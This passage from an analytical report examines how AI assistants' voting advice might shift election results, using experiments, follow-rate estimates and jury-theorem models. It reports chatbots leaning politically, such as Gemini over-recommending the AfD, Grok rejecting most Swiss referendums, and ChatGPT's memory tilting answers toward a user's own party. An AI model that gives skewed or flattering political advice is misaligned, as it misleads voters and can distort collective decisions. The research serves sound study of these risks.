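A chatbot told to persuade presents the best case for its side, whatever the user wants, and keeps arguing when the user objects. An assistant asked for help normally starts with the voter's own priorities. It may describe both sides, refuse to choose, or recommend the option she already preferred, in which case her vote stays the same.

Many participants in the persuasion experiments already disagreed with the position the chatbot argued for, whereas voters who ask for advice often do so because they know nothing about the contest and have no opinion to change. The experimental results may therefore overstate how much ordinary advice matters in a presidential race and understate how much it matters in a school board election.

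An early study, *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024), tried to measure the effect on voters of chatbots that had not been told to persuade. It recruited 935 registered US voters while Joe Biden was still running for president. Of these, 695 discussed Biden's and Trump's policies with Claude 3 Opus, Llama 3 or GPT-4 Turbo over five exchanges, and the other 240 wrote down their own thoughts. The models had no instruction to favour either candidate, but all three leaned towards Biden.

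Before and after the conversation, participants divided 100% between the candidates according to how far they leaned towards each. Biden's average share rose from 50.8% to 52.4%. Compared with the group that only wrote, the increase was 1.5 to 2.3 points, depending on the model. Biden's lead in vote choices grew much more, from 0.7% to 4.6%, partly because Potter and colleagues counted anyone at exactly 50% as undecided and anyone above that as a Biden voter. A move from 50% to 51% therefore added a whole vote. Even so, 24% of initially neutral participants moved towards Biden, while his existing supporters hardly changed on average. This suggests that a chatbot's lean affects undecided people most.

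The study is dated, since the models are obsolete and Biden left the race. It measured how people leaned immediately after the conversation, not how they eventually voted. Discussing two candidates' policies with a chatbot is also different from asking it whom to vote for.

Two experiments outside politics come closer to testing advice, and both found that people changed little. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants decided on a donation after discussing it with an AI adviser or another person, or without any advice. Participants rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and the AI stated its opinion more often. Yet donations did not differ between the three groups.

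Hackenburg and colleagues also tested donations, but they told the AI to raise money for Save the Children. People could donate any part of a £1 bonus, and those who had talked with the AI gave about 21 pence more than those who had a neutral conversation. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare directly, but the results fit the idea that the instruction to persuade matters more than how convincing people find the chatbot.

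*Do People Follow AI Advice?* (2026) measured how far 400 people moved towards an AI's recommendation when choosing a pension portfolio. For every 10 points of extra distance between a person's first choice and the recommendation, about 9 remained in the final choice. If everyone moved the same fraction of the way, that fraction was only about 7%, and the margin of error includes no movement. However, these people had made a choice before they saw the advice, while a voter facing a list of unfamiliar judges has no first choice to stick to.

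Voters may also be less on guard with an assistant than with a campaign. Participants in Lin and colleagues' experiments knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025). *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) tested the effect of such knowledge on 60 British policy issues, chosen because AI had been persuasive on them in earlier research. Telling people about a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on every issue, by an estimated two points or more. If an assistant leans without anyone intending it to, there is no such intent to disclose, so its users get no similar warning.

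*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that tailored messages and interactive conversations were not clearly more persuasive than one generic message. A chatbot could therefore push many different voters in the same direction by giving them all the same argument, even with little information about any of them.

### What voting advice applications suggest

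Voting advice applications are useful for studying how often voters follow advice, because they openly tell users which party fits them best. But the effect of the advice is hard to separate from the kind of person who seeks it. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* cites research finding that the heaviest users are young and highly educated and follow politics closely. Such people may be more likely to vote, and better able to find a suitable party, even without an application. If 70% of an application's users vote for the party it ranked first, many of them may have preferred that party before using it.

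Experiments avoid this problem by randomly choosing who gets the advice. The political scientist Semra Sevi and her colleagues ran three with nearly 2,900 voters under 35 who did not identify with a party. Participants could talk with a voting advice chatbot that tailored the conversation to their priorities. According to Macdonald (2026), participants learned a lot about where the parties stood, but the researchers found no effect on whether they began to identify with one.

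This is the best evidence that people can learn from an AI adviser without following it. But attachment to a party is a demanding test, because someone can vote for a party once on a chatbot's advice without considering herself a supporter. Many people probably also follow advice more readily in contests they care little about, and these experiments did not cover school boards or ballot measures.

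The German study of Gemini can't show whether people would follow such advice, because the respondents never saw the recommendations.

### How high the follow rate could be

The follow rate, π, is the product of three shares:

π = *a* × *r* × *f*

Here *a* is the share of voters who ask an assistant how to vote, *r* is the share of those voters who get a recommendation, and *f* is the share of voters given a recommendation who follow it instead of their own judgment.

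Only *a* has a reasonable estimate. As calculated earlier from Pew's survey, 2 to 4% of US adults were using chatbots for suggestions about how to choose a candidate. If they voted at the same rate as everyone else, they also made up 2 to 4% of voters. If only half of all adults voted but everyone who asked a chatbot did, the figure would be 4 to 8%. Some voters will also have asked after Pew finished its interviews.

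The share of voters who got a recommendation is very uncertain. Chatbots gave almost no outright recommendations in the Princeton audit, but they named a party in nearly half their answers in the American test with six invented voters. Real voters can also rephrase a question if a chatbot refuses to answer.

Nobody has measured *f* in a real election. The experiments on donations and pensions suggest that it could be low, at least among people who already have a preference, but it could be close to 100% among voters who just want to finish a long ballot. The persuasion experiments can't be used to estimate *f*, because they measure how many people a determined advocate can convert, not how many would accept a suggestion they asked for.

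A defensible range for the follow rate in the 2026 national electorate is therefore almost zero to about 4%. The top of the range assumes that everyone who asked got a recommendation and adopted it, which is very unlikely. If 3% of voters asked, half of them got a recommendation and half of those adopted it, the follow rate would be 0.75%, but both halves are hypothetical figures used to show the arithmetic. No evidence supports a best estimate within the range.

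The range also doesn't apply to every contest. Pew asked about the elections as a whole, so its figures don't measure how many people wanted help with a particular primary, judge or ballot measure. In a contest that most voters know little about, the share who ask for advice and the share who follow it could both be well above the national average.

Researchers could measure *f* without pushing anyone towards a particular side. They could recruit voters who already plan to consult an assistant, and have it work out a recommendation for each. A random half would see the recommendation, and the rest would see only a neutral description of the options. After the election, the researchers would compare how often each group voted for the option the assistant recommended. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second did so, the recommendation would have changed the votes of about one person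 in ten. That difference would not count people who followed the recommendation but would have voted the same way anyway, so it would give a lower limit for *f*.

An ongoing study of ballot measures could partly answer this question. *Could AI help us be more thoughtful voters?*, from the University of Chicago, describes CivicChats, a tool that lets people record a yes, no or undecided position on a measure and update it as they discuss the measure with a chatbot. The researchers will compare the tool's three modes with alternatives that don't use a chatbot. They plan to measure how well voters understand the measures, how confident they are in their decisions and how well they can justify them. The recorded positions could also show when people change their minds during a conversation.

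## When shared advice could change a result

Nobody has measured how many voters follow an assistant's advice, but we can calculate how many would have to follow it to change a result.

Take a contest with two options, such as yes and no on a school bond. When one voter moves from no to yes, no loses a vote and yes gains one, so the margin changes by two votes. A voter who moves the other way undoes this. The change in the margin is therefore twice the net share of all voters who switch, which depends on three things:

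change in margin = 2 × *a* × *c* × *b*

Here *a* is the share of voters who consult an assistant, and *c* is the share of those voters who switch their vote because of its advice. *b* measures how one-sided the switches are, as the share that go to yes minus the share that go to no. It is 1 if every switch goes to yes and 0 if the two directions balance.

The formula counts only people who would have voted on the bond anyway. Someone who would have left that line blank but votes because of the advice shifts the margin by one vote, not the two that come from switching sides. This matters for contests near the end of a long ballot, because many people skip them.

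Suppose a million people vote, 100,000 of them consult an assistant, and 5,000 change their vote because of it. If each switch is independent and equally likely to go either way, the switches nearly cancel out. The typical difference between the two directions is the square root of 5,000, or about 71 voters, which changes the margin by about 140 votes. If all 5,000 switch the same way, the margin changes by 10,000 votes, or one percentage point. If 60% go one way and 40% the other, it changes by 2,000 votes.

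The size of the electorate matters a lot when the switches are random, but not when they all go the same way. In each row below, 0.5% of voters switch.

| Voters | Voters who switch | Typical change in margin if directions are random | Change in margin if all switch the same way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 10 | 6 votes (0.3 points) | 20 votes (1 point) |
| 1,000,000 | 5,000 | 140 votes (0.014 points) | 10,000 votes (1 point) |
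| 100,000,000 | 500,000 | 1,400 votes (0.0014 points) | 1,000,000 votes (1 point) |

Random switching could decide a very close school board race, but it would almost never decide a national one.

The example's 10% is probably too high for a national election. Pew's figures suggest that 2 to 4% of American adults wanted help choosing a candidate in 2026.

People who follow an assistant do not all switch, because it often recommends what they would have chosen anyway. The same formula can use the follow rate, π:

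change in margin = 2 × π × tilt

The tilt is the share of followers whom the assistant tells to vote yes, minus the share who would have voted yes without it. If followers would have split evenly and the assistant recommends yes to 60% of them, the tilt is 10 points. That tilt changes the margin by 0.8 points at a follow rate of 4%, the top of the range estimated earlier for the US, and by 0.15 points at a follow rate of 0.75%.

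A change in the margin affects the result only if it helps the losing side by more than that side's deficit. At a follow rate of 4%, a measure that would otherwise fail by 51% to 49% would pass if the tilt towards yes were more than 25 points. At 0.75%, no tilt would be enough, because the margin would change by only 1.5 points even if every follower switched from no to yes.

### What the German figures imply

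With several parties, the change in one party's share is easier to calculate and equals π × tilt. In the German study, Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of respondents, while just under 15% reported voting for it. If 12% of all voters had followed Gemini completely, this 14-point excess would have added about 1.7 points to the AfD's vote share.

The 12% is an illustrative assumption. In *Bundestagswahl 2025* (2025), a telephone survey of 1,002 eligible voters by the German digital industry association Bitkom, 43% said they would like advice from an AI before deciding how to vote. But that doesn't mean they would ask for it, much less follow it.

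The expert model, which matched the same respondents to parties by their stated views, recommended the AfD to about 19% of them. Gemini's share was 10 points higher, so the effect would be 1.2 points if 12% of voters followed Gemini rather than something like a voting advice application. The other 0.5 points would come from any adviser that considered only taxes, immigration and climate, so 1.2 points is the better estimate of what Gemini's own lean would add.

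The larger figure also depends on what respondents said about their votes. The AfD officially won 20.8%, well above its share in the survey. *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?* suggests that some respondents may have been reluctant to admit voting for the party. Using the official result instead would reduce the excess to about 8 points and the effect to one point. Those figures are probably too low, since Gemini would likely have recommended the AfD more often in a sample with more AfD supporters. Dishonest answers about past votes can't explain the gap between Gemini and the expert model, because neither used those answers.

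Both calculations assume that all the followers use Gemini or assistants with the same lean, resemble the survey's respondents, and tell the assistant only their views on the same three issues. They also assume that everyone else votes as before and that turnout stays the same. The least plausible assumption is that everyone who gets the advice follows it, and the effect shrinks in proportion when fewer people do.

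| Share of all voters who follow Gemini | Added to the AfD's share, compared with reported votes (points) | Added to the AfD's share, compared with the expert model (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 6% | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| 3% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.1 |

For example, if 12% of voters ask a chatbot for advice but only half of them follow it, the 6% row applies. The table still assumes that people are equally willing to follow every recommendation. Many Germans would refuse to vote for a far-right party whatever a chatbot told them. If they ignored advice to vote for the AfD, while AfD supporters followed advice to vote for another party, the AfD would lose votes even though Gemini recommended it too often.

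Gemini rarely recommended Die Linke or the BSW, a party that had split from Die Linke, but its totals for the CDU/CSU, the SPD and the Greens were close to their reported votes. The AfD's gain would therefore not come mainly from its largest rivals. The party would gain about 1.7 points on the CDU/CSU, whereas in a two-party race it would gain twice that.

### Seat thresholds

A German party normally needs 5% of the party vote to win any seats from its list. In 2025, the BSW officially received 4.98%, falling fewer than 10,000 votes short. With 5%, it would have won about 35 of the 630 seats in parliament.

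A party with 5% support would lose 0.02 points, roughly the BSW's shortfall, if an assistant never recommended it and just 0.4% of voters followed the assistant's advice. By comparison, a large party would gain about 12 seats if it took an extra 1.7 points from other parties in parliament. The party that gains or loses the most votes because of an assistant's advice therefore does not always gain or lose the most seats.

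### Lessons from ballot order

Advice should help or hurt little-known candidates more, because voters have less other information to weigh against it. Research on the order of names on the ballot supports this. Since 1975, California has used a lottery to order candidates for statewide offices. Officials draw letters to make a random alphabet, then rotate the resulting order of candidates through the state's 80 assembly districts. Ho and Imai (2008), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment*, used this lottery to measure how being listed first affected the votes of 473 candidates between 1978 and 2002.

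In general elections, being listed first on the ballot had no detectable effect on the vote shares of Democrats or Republicans. In primaries, where voters can't use party labels to tell candidates apart, it added about 1.9 percentage points to a Democrat's share and 2.2 to a Republican's. Candidates for superintendent of education, the one nonpartisan office in the data, gained about two points in general elections and 3.4 in primaries. Ho and Imai calculated that ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of the primaries.

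Later research found that candidates listed first in California's city council and school board elections won four to five percentage points more often than they would have if order had no effect. Position also affects results in Denmark, where voters choose from party lists. But in Texas, which has ordered its propositions by lottery since 1986, being listed first does not seem to help a measure pass. A weak cue may easily sway voters when they choose between unfamiliar names, but not when they decide on a proposal they can read.

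A chatbot's recommendation probably influences a voter more than the order of names on the ballot does, but few voters see a recommendation, while all of them see the ballot. Being listed first in a primary gives a candidate a two-point advantage. If 3% of voters consulted an assistant, its advice would have to gain a candidate a net two-thirds of those voters to have the same effect. If 10% consulted it, a net fifth would be enough.

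### Lessons from newspaper endorsements

Newspaper endorsements are a closer parallel, since they tell readers whom to vote for. Chiang and Knight (2011), in *Media Bias and Influence*, found that endorsements had more influence on moderate voters and on people more likely to see them. An earlier version, by Knight and Chiang (2008), gives detailed estimates based on a sample of 32,014 people from daily surveys before the 2000 and 2004 presidential elections. Knight and Chiang compared the voting intentions of a newspaper's readers before and after it published its endorsement.

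Newspaper endorsements persuaded more people when they were surprising. In 2000, endorsements in the Denver Post and the Chicago Sun-Times won over about 3% of readers. The New York Times's endorsement of Al Gore and the Dallas Morning News's endorsement of George W. Bush each won over less than 1%, because readers could have predicted them. If every newspaper had endorsed the Democrat, his share among all voters would have been about four points higher than if every newspaper had endorsed the Republican.

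The four-point figure depends on a statistical model that gives surprising endorsements more weight. When Knight and Chiang treated all endorsements alike, they found no clear effect. This fits their explanation that readers discount a newspaper's known bias. If readers do this, a predictable lean would give neither party a lasting advantage.

Users can't as easily make the same allowance for an assistant. A regular reader of the New York Times roughly knows the politics of its editorial page. Someone who asks Gemini about a German election probably doesn't know that it recommends the AfD more often than an expert-based model would. The same assistant may also lean a different way in another country. Users who knew its leaning might discount its advice, which would make the effect smaller than the formula's estimate.

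If 10% of voters consulted an assistant and it persuaded 3% of them, as the most persuasive endorsements did with readers, the margin between two candidates would change by 0.6 points. If only 3% of voters consulted it, the margin would change by about 0.2 points.

### One lean in many contests

A newspaper usually endorses candidates in its own area, but an AI assistant answers questions about contests everywhere. A voter may also use it for a whole ballot. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes Mia Taylor doing this for dozens of local contests. If an assistant leans towards incumbents or against ballot measures, it can influence all those contests in the same way.

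Imagine 1,000 local races between an incumbent and a challenger, with 20,000 voters each. Without any advice, the incumbents' margins would be spread evenly between a 20-point loss and a 20-point win. Now suppose an AI assistant's advice leads 100 voters in each race to switch candidates. If each voter switches in a random direction, the winner changes in only about two races. If they all switch to the incumbent, about 25 incumbents who would have lost win instead.

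Even then, the advice would leave 97.5% of the results unchanged, and someone studying any one race would see nothing unusual in a one-point shift. But 25 extra incumbents could matter if they all sat in the same state legislature. Nobody has shown that assistants favour incumbents. The closest evidence of a lean that recurs across contests comes from Barmettler's Swiss test, in which Grok answered no to 45 of 48 referendums.

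### Would opposing leans cancel out?

Chatbots do not all lean the same way. *Die meisten KI geben fundierte und ausgewogene Politikempfehlungen* (Fratzscher, 2026) compares five chatbots' assessments of German parties on economic and social indicators. SuperGrok, a paid version of Grok, rated the AfD the most effective future government on nearly half of the indicators. Its assessments differed sharply from those of the other four.

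Whether such leans cancel depends on how many people follow each assistant. Suppose 80% of followers use an assistant that leans 10 points left, and 20% use one that leans 10 points right. The combined lean is 6 points left. The less popular assistant would have to lean 40 points right to bring the combined lean to zero. Some cancellation is likely when assistants disagree, but an exact balance would be a coincidence, and it would have to happen again in each contest.

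In some elections, different chatbots' advice clearly leans the same way. A left-leaning voter in Japan who tried the five models that Stanford FSI describes would have found much the same lean towards the Communist Party in each.

Inconsistent advice doesn't necessarily cancel out either. Liberties, a European civil liberties organisation, tested ChatGPT and Gemini on five sets of beliefs, each matching one party in Hungary's 2026 election. It found the answers unstable and impossible to reproduce. Random errors would harm individual voters but mostly cancel out in the vote totals. In the German study, however, Gemini leaned towards the AfD again in a second run, even though some individual answers changed.

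Leans caused by personalisation are more likely to offset each other. The Center for Information Technology Policy found that ChatGPT's memory moved answers slightly towards the user's own party, so answers to Democrats and Republicans shifted in opposite directions. Most of these users would probably have voted for their own party anyway. The effect can still be large in a single conversation. When one Michigan Democrat who cared most about protecting democracy asked about the Senate race, ChatGPT gave a neutral answer with memory off but recommended the Democratic candidate with memory on.

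### Campaigns and loyal voters

Campaigns can also respond. If assistants say little about a challenger, her campaign can publish clear pages about her positions for the assistants to find. Writing pages so that AI systems will use them is called generative engine optimisation, the subject of *VoteGEO-Bench*. But if one campaign does this better than its rival, the advice might then lean its way instead. A campaign also has to notice the problem first, and it can't see what an assistant tells voters in private, whereas it can read and answer a newspaper endorsement. A candidate for governor can pay people to test every major assistant each day, but a school board candidate probably can't, so this defence is weakest in the contests where advice may matter most.

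Another reason to expect small effects is that few strong partisans will change their vote for president because of a chatbot, so *c* should be low in such a race. In the endorsement research, moderates, who made up less than half the sample, responded much more strongly than readers as a whole. Yet in the example with a million voters, the margin could change by a full point even though 95% of the people who consulted the assistant kept their original choice. Voters also can't use party loyalty to choose between candidates in a primary, and it often helps them little on a ballot measure.

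### Looking for an effect in real elections

No published study seems to have estimated the effect of AI voting advice on the result of a real election. The UK government's AI Security Institute says widespread use of biased chatbots could affect outcomes, but that evidence on actual use and its effects on political beliefs is hard to find. The BallotBot experiment by Ash and colleagues came close because it collected reported votes after the 2024 election, but its chatbot did not recommend how to vote.

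*Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used real conversations to study how an election can change what people say to AI about politics. It compared what they said just before and just after news organisations could report a presidential result, and found that hostility towards the other side rose abruptly at that point. It does not show that the conversations changed anyone's vote.

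To estimate the effect on an election, researchers would need to know what assistants told voters, how those people voted, and how they would have voted otherwise. Cen and colleagues recorded models' answers throughout the 2024 campaign, which helps show what voters were told, but they did not observe real users' conversations. In the Princeton audit, researchers got closer by sending questions through 160 people's own ChatGPT accounts, and they also asked those people how they intended to vote for the Senate. Asking them again after the election would show who had changed their mind, but not whether ChatGPT was the reason.

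Comparing places where many people use assistants with places where few do could be badly misleading. Counties with many ChatGPT users are probably younger and better educated than others, and would vote differently even if ChatGPT did not exist. Research on ballot order had a similar problem. One study reported that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 from being first on the ballot instead of last. Ho and Imai later showed that Republican registration, which the order of names could not have affected, followed almost the same pattern across the districts, because the districts that listed Bush first had more Republicans.

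Researchers have dealt with this problem in studies of other media. Knight and Chiang describe one that relied on Fox News reaching some American towns before others. It estimated that the channel persuaded 3 to 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. In an experiment before Virginia's 2005 election for governor, subscriptions to the Washington Post made people eight percentage points more likely to vote for the Democrat.

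A company could create a similar opportunity by introducing election answers in some randomly chosen districts before others. It could also randomise the order in which its assistant describes the candidates in each district. One candidate has to come first anyway, so this would be easier to defend than giving a recommendation to some voters and withholding it from others. Researchers could then check whether candidates did better in the districts where the assistant described them first.

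Researchers would need to study many contests to detect the effect. If 3% of voters consulted an assistant and the order changed the votes of one in ten of them, all in the same direction, a candidate's share would rise by 0.3 percentage points. Ordinary differences between districts would hide a change that small in a single race, and even hundreds of races might not be enough to reveal it. Researchers would also need to know how many people in each district asked about the contest, which only the companies can tell them.

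## How a shared adviser can make a majority less reliable

Even if researchers could show that an assistant had changed a result, they would not know whether the new result was better. To judge that, we need a question with a right answer. Suppose a town votes on which of two plans would repair its schools for less money over 20 years. One plan is cheaper, but nobody knows which at the time of the vote. A voter who judges alone picks the cheaper plan with probability *p*, which we call her competence.

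Condorcet's jury theorem, from 1785, makes four main assumptions about a majority vote. There are two options, one of which is correct. People vote for the option they believe is correct. They all have the same probability of choosing correctly, which is above one half. Their votes are also independent, so one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more or less likely. Under these conditions, a majority becomes more likely to be right as the electorate grows, and the probability approaches 100%.

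For example, with three voters and *p* = 0.55, all three are right with probability 0.55³, or about 0.17. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.55² × 0.45, or about 0.41. The majority is therefore right 57.5% of the time, slightly more often than a single voter would be.

| Independent voters, each right 55% of the time | Probability that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 55% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
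| 101 | 84% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% |

In a large electorate, the share of correct votes settles close to 55%, just as a coin that lands heads 55% of the time produces close to 55% heads over many tosses. Since 55% is enough to win, the majority is almost never wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems*, a very large electorate is almost surely right even if some voters are less competent than others, as long as they are competent on average.

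Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that if 100,000 independent voters were each right 51% of the time, the majority would choose the wrong option about once in eight billion decisions. No real electorate is that reliable, and Dietrich and Spiekermann attribute the unrealistic result mainly to the assumption that voters are independent.

### Three meanings of independence

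People may call voters independent because those voters have no contact with each other. Secret ballots stop one vote from influencing another, and some voters never discuss the question with anyone.

The jury theorem requires voters' mistakes to be statistically independent. Two strangers in the town might ask the same assistant which plan is cheaper. If it names the wrong plan, both become more likely to vote for that plan, even though they have no contact with each other. So if one of them turns out to be wrong, that is a reason to suspect the assistant and to expect that the other was wrong too.

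A weaker condition is that voters' mistakes are not associated once we hold their common causes fixed. If we know what the assistant told the two strangers, one stranger's mistake gives us no further reason to expect the other's. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent opinions?*, distinguish four versions of statistical independence and argue that the right one depends on factors such as what evidence people share.

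Assistants are only one possible common cause. In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann's earlier paper, a government asks many economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming. The economists never talk to each other, but they all rely on the same data, which make the banks look healthier than they are. Asking more economists hardly helps, because most of them make the same mistake.

The weaker condition is much more realistic for voters who don't influence each other, but Condorcet's conclusion does not follow from it. Voters who are competent overall may do worse than chance when their common sources mislead them. Suppose half of all questions are easy and half are hard, and each voter gets 99% of the easy ones and 49% of the hard ones right. A single voter is right 74% of the time. The majority in a very large electorate is right on almost every easy question and wrong on almost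 every hard one, so it is right only about 50% of the time.

Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore proved a more modest theorem. It assumes that voters do better than chance by any given amount at least as often as they do worse by the same amount, which rules out the example above. Under this assumption, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but as a group grows, its accuracy approaches the share of questions on which voters do better than chance. If that share is 80%, even a very large electorate will be wrong on about one question in five.

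### When many voters copy one adviser

The standard model of a shared adviser predates today's AI assistants. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) introduced a version in which the adviser is exactly as competent as the voters. *An Epistemic Theory of Democracy* (Goodin and Spiekermann, 2018) allows the adviser to be more or less competent than the voters.

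In this model, the adviser recommends the same option to everyone. Each voter copies the recommendation with probability π, the follow rate, and otherwise judges alone with competence *p*. The share of correct votes in a large electorate is then:

- π + (1 − π)*p* if the adviser is right, because all the followers and a share *p* of the other voters are right
- (1 − π)*p* if the adviser is wrong, because only voters who judge alone can be right

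A wrong adviser carries the vote if the second share is below one half:

(1 − π)*p* < 1/2, which means π > 1 − 1/(2*p*)

At *p* = 0.55, the threshold is 1 − 1/1.1, or about 9%. Suppose a million people vote and the adviser is wrong. If 8% copy the adviser, 920,000 people judge alone and 506,000 of them correctly vote for the cheaper plan, which still wins. If 10% copy the adviser, 900,000 judge alone and 495,000 vote for the cheaper plan, which loses by 10,000 votes.

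Above the threshold, a large majority is right only when its adviser is right. If the adviser is right 80% of the time, the majority's accuracy falls from nearly 100% to 80%. If the adviser is no better than a typical voter, the majority's accuracy falls to 55%, so the majority of a million voters is no more reliable than a single voter.

The average voter still benefits from the better adviser. At a follow rate of 10%, each voter is right 57.5% of the time (10% × 80% + 90% × 55%), compared with 55% without advice. The group does worse even though its members do better individually, as with Kleinberg and Raghavan's hiring firms.

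The earlier margin formula, in which the margin changes by 2 × π × tilt, gives the same threshold. When the adviser is wrong, all its followers vote for the wrong plan, although a share *p* of them would otherwise have chosen the right one. The tilt is therefore −*p*, so the right plan's lead of 2*p* − 1 shrinks by 2π*p* and disappears when π reaches 1 − 1/(2*p*).

At a national follow rate of 4%, the top of the range estimated earlier for the US in 2026, wrong advice could produce a wrong majority in a large electorate only if *p* were below about 52.1%. At a follow rate of 0.75%, *p* would have to be below 50.4%. Shared advice on today's scale could therefore invalidate the jury theorem's conclusion only on questions where voters judging alone would be almost evenly split. The risk is greater in obscure local contests, where the follow rate may be higher and voters may be less likely to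 judge correctly on their own.

The threshold is sharp only in large electorates. With 1,001 voters and a follow rate of 8%, which is below the threshold, an adviser who is right 80% of the time still reduces the majority's accuracy from 99.9% to about 93%. When the adviser is wrong, an average of only 50.6% of votes are correct, and with so few voters, chance can easily overturn that lead.

The threshold also depends on two simplifications:

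- **Everyone gets the same recommendation.** Real assistants are less consistent. If an assistant that mostly recommends the wrong plan still recommends the right one to 20% of its followers, the threshold rises from 9% to 14%.
- **Followers would have judged as well as anyone else.** If they would only have guessed, while the electorate as a whole still had an average competence of 55%, the threshold would be 10%. If they would have been right 90% of the time, it would be under 6%, because copying would waste better judgment.

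With three or more options, the threshold depends on Δ, the gap between the shares of voters who, judging alone, would choose the correct option and its closest rival. *To Lead or to be Led* (Karge, Burkhardt and colleagues, 2024) proves that a large electorate is almost surely right if the follow rate is below Δ/(1 + Δ). With two options, Δ = 2*p* − 1, which gives the same threshold as before. In a crowded primary where 30% of voters would pick the best candidate and 25% the runner-up, the threshold is 0.05/1.05, or about 4.8%. A wrong adviser that backs the runner-up therefore needs fewer followers to change the result when the vote is split among many candidates.

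*When Diversity in Voting Trumps Ability* (Karge, 2025) counts a group as more diverse if its members copy the adviser less. Karge derives when this kind of diversity is worth more than extra competence. If voters choosing between two options are right 55% of the time on their own (*p* = 0.55) and follow the adviser 10% of the time, the result implies that reducing the follow rate by one percentage point protects a large electorate from a wrong adviser about as well as raising every voter's competence by 0.6 percentage points.

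### Why a better adviser can do more harm

The model has a fixed follow rate, but people have good reason to copy an adviser who knows more than they do. Cato and Inoue (2022), in *Are good leaders truly good?*, first consider voters who know how accurate the adviser is and want their own votes to be correct. If the adviser is more accurate than each of them, they should all copy the recommendation. The majority is then exactly as accurate as the adviser, however many people vote.

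Following a shared adviser can make a small group more reliable. A majority vote among about 70 independent voters, each right 55% of the time, is about as accurate as one adviser who is right 80% of the time. Copying that adviser would therefore help a school committee of nine but hurt a town of 20,000, provided the town's voters would otherwise judge independently and better than chance.

Cato and Inoue also simulate voters who copy less readily. They assume that 20% of voters copy an adviser who is right 80% of the time, but only 5% copy one who is right 60% of the time. As the electorate grows, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% with the less accurate adviser but levels off at about 80% with the more accurate one.

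This result depends on the follow rates Cato and Inoue chose. If 20% of voters also copied the weaker adviser, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. But more accurate AI assistants could have higher follow rates, because improving a model may attract more users and lead them to check its advice less. The majority could then become less reliable even as the advice improved.

### How small a correlation is enough

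Researchers who study voters often measure how strongly their votes are correlated, and not how many people copy an adviser. Karge (2026), in *Bridging Dependence*, translates one measure into the other. If the adviser is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is:

ρ = π²

The follow rate, π, is squared because the adviser links two votes only if both voters copy its recommendation, which happens with probability π × π. At the 9% threshold, the correlation is only 0.0083.

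| Competence of voters judging alone | Follow rate at the threshold | Correlation between two votes at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 51% | 2.0% | 0.0004 |
| 52% | 3.8% | 0.0015 |
| 55% | 9.1% | 0.0083 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 0.028 |
| 70% | 28.6% | 0.082 |

If the adviser's accuracy, *q*, differs from *p*, the formula becomes:

ρ = π² × *q*(1 − *q*) / [*m*(1 − *m*)]

Here *m* = π*q* + (1 − π)*p* is the average accuracy of a vote. An adviser that is right 80% of the time creates a correlation of only about 0.005 at the same 9% threshold, because its recommendations vary less between right and wrong.

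Correlations this small would be almost impossible to notice by comparing two people. Even over 10,000 questions, two voters whose mistakes were unrelated would typically show a correlation of about 0.01 in either direction by chance. Researchers would need to compare many voters, or ask them whether they had used the same assistant.

These figures measure the correlation between voters, so they are not comparable with the much higher correlations between AI models. Three assistants can make nearly all the same mistakes while votes across the electorate are barely correlated, because most people never ask an assistant.

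The correlation alone also doesn't determine how reliable a majority is. By the formula for the effective number of advisers, a correlation of 0.0083 makes any number of voters worth at most 121 independent ones. A majority of 121 independent voters with *p* = 0.55 would be right about 87% of the time. But just above the threshold, where the correlation is about 0.0083, the majority of a large group is right only 55% of the time if the shared adviser is no better than the voters. The effective number reflects how much the share of correct votes varies, but not how often it falls below one half. With a shared adviser, that share takes one of two values, depending on whether the adviser is right, and the lower one is just under 50%.

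### More than one adviser

Voters choose among several assistants, which may limit the damage. Suppose two advisers are each right 80% of the time, and 8% of voters copy each one. The other 84% judge alone and are each right with probability *p* = 0.55, so their correct votes make up 46.2% of the total. If only one adviser is right, the share of correct votes rises to 54.2%, and the majority is right. The share falls below one half only if both advisers are wrong.

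The majority's accuracy therefore depends on how often the advisers are both wrong. With these numbers, the probability of that is 0.04 plus 0.16 times the correlation between their errors.

| Relationship between the two advisers' errors | Both wrong | Majority right |
|---|---|---|
| Never wrong together | 0% | nearly 100% |
| Independent | 4% | 96% |
| Error correlation of 0.56 | 13% | 87% |
| Always wrong together | 20% | 80% |

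Hossain and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.56 among three leading models on a task unrelated to voting. If errors in assistants' voting advice had a similar correlation, splitting the same number of followers between two assistants would remove less than half of the damage that a single assistant would do.

The first row shows that a negative correlation can make a majority more reliable. Advisers who make opposite mistakes protect the electorate from error better than advisers whose mistakes are unrelated. *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks* (2025) likewise notes that some kinds of negative correlation strengthen the jury theorem's effect, while positive correlation can weaken or reverse it.

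The majority is also less reliable when one adviser has most of the followers. If 14% of voters copied one adviser and 2% copied another, the majority would be right only 80% of the time, even if the advisers' errors were independent, because the smaller adviser would have too few followers to change the result when the larger one was wrong. If the same 16% were split equally among five independent advisers, the majority would be right more than 99% of the time, because at least four of the five would have to be wrong for the majority to be wrong.

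*Following Leaders*, a chapter of Goodin and Spiekermann's book, similarly finds that uncorrelated advisers can be fairly harmless if there are many of them and they are reasonably competent. Many local opinion leaders can also offset the influence of a few big ones. A voter who asks a neighbour on the school board about the repair plans may therefore make the majority more reliable, even if the neighbour is less accurate than an assistant.

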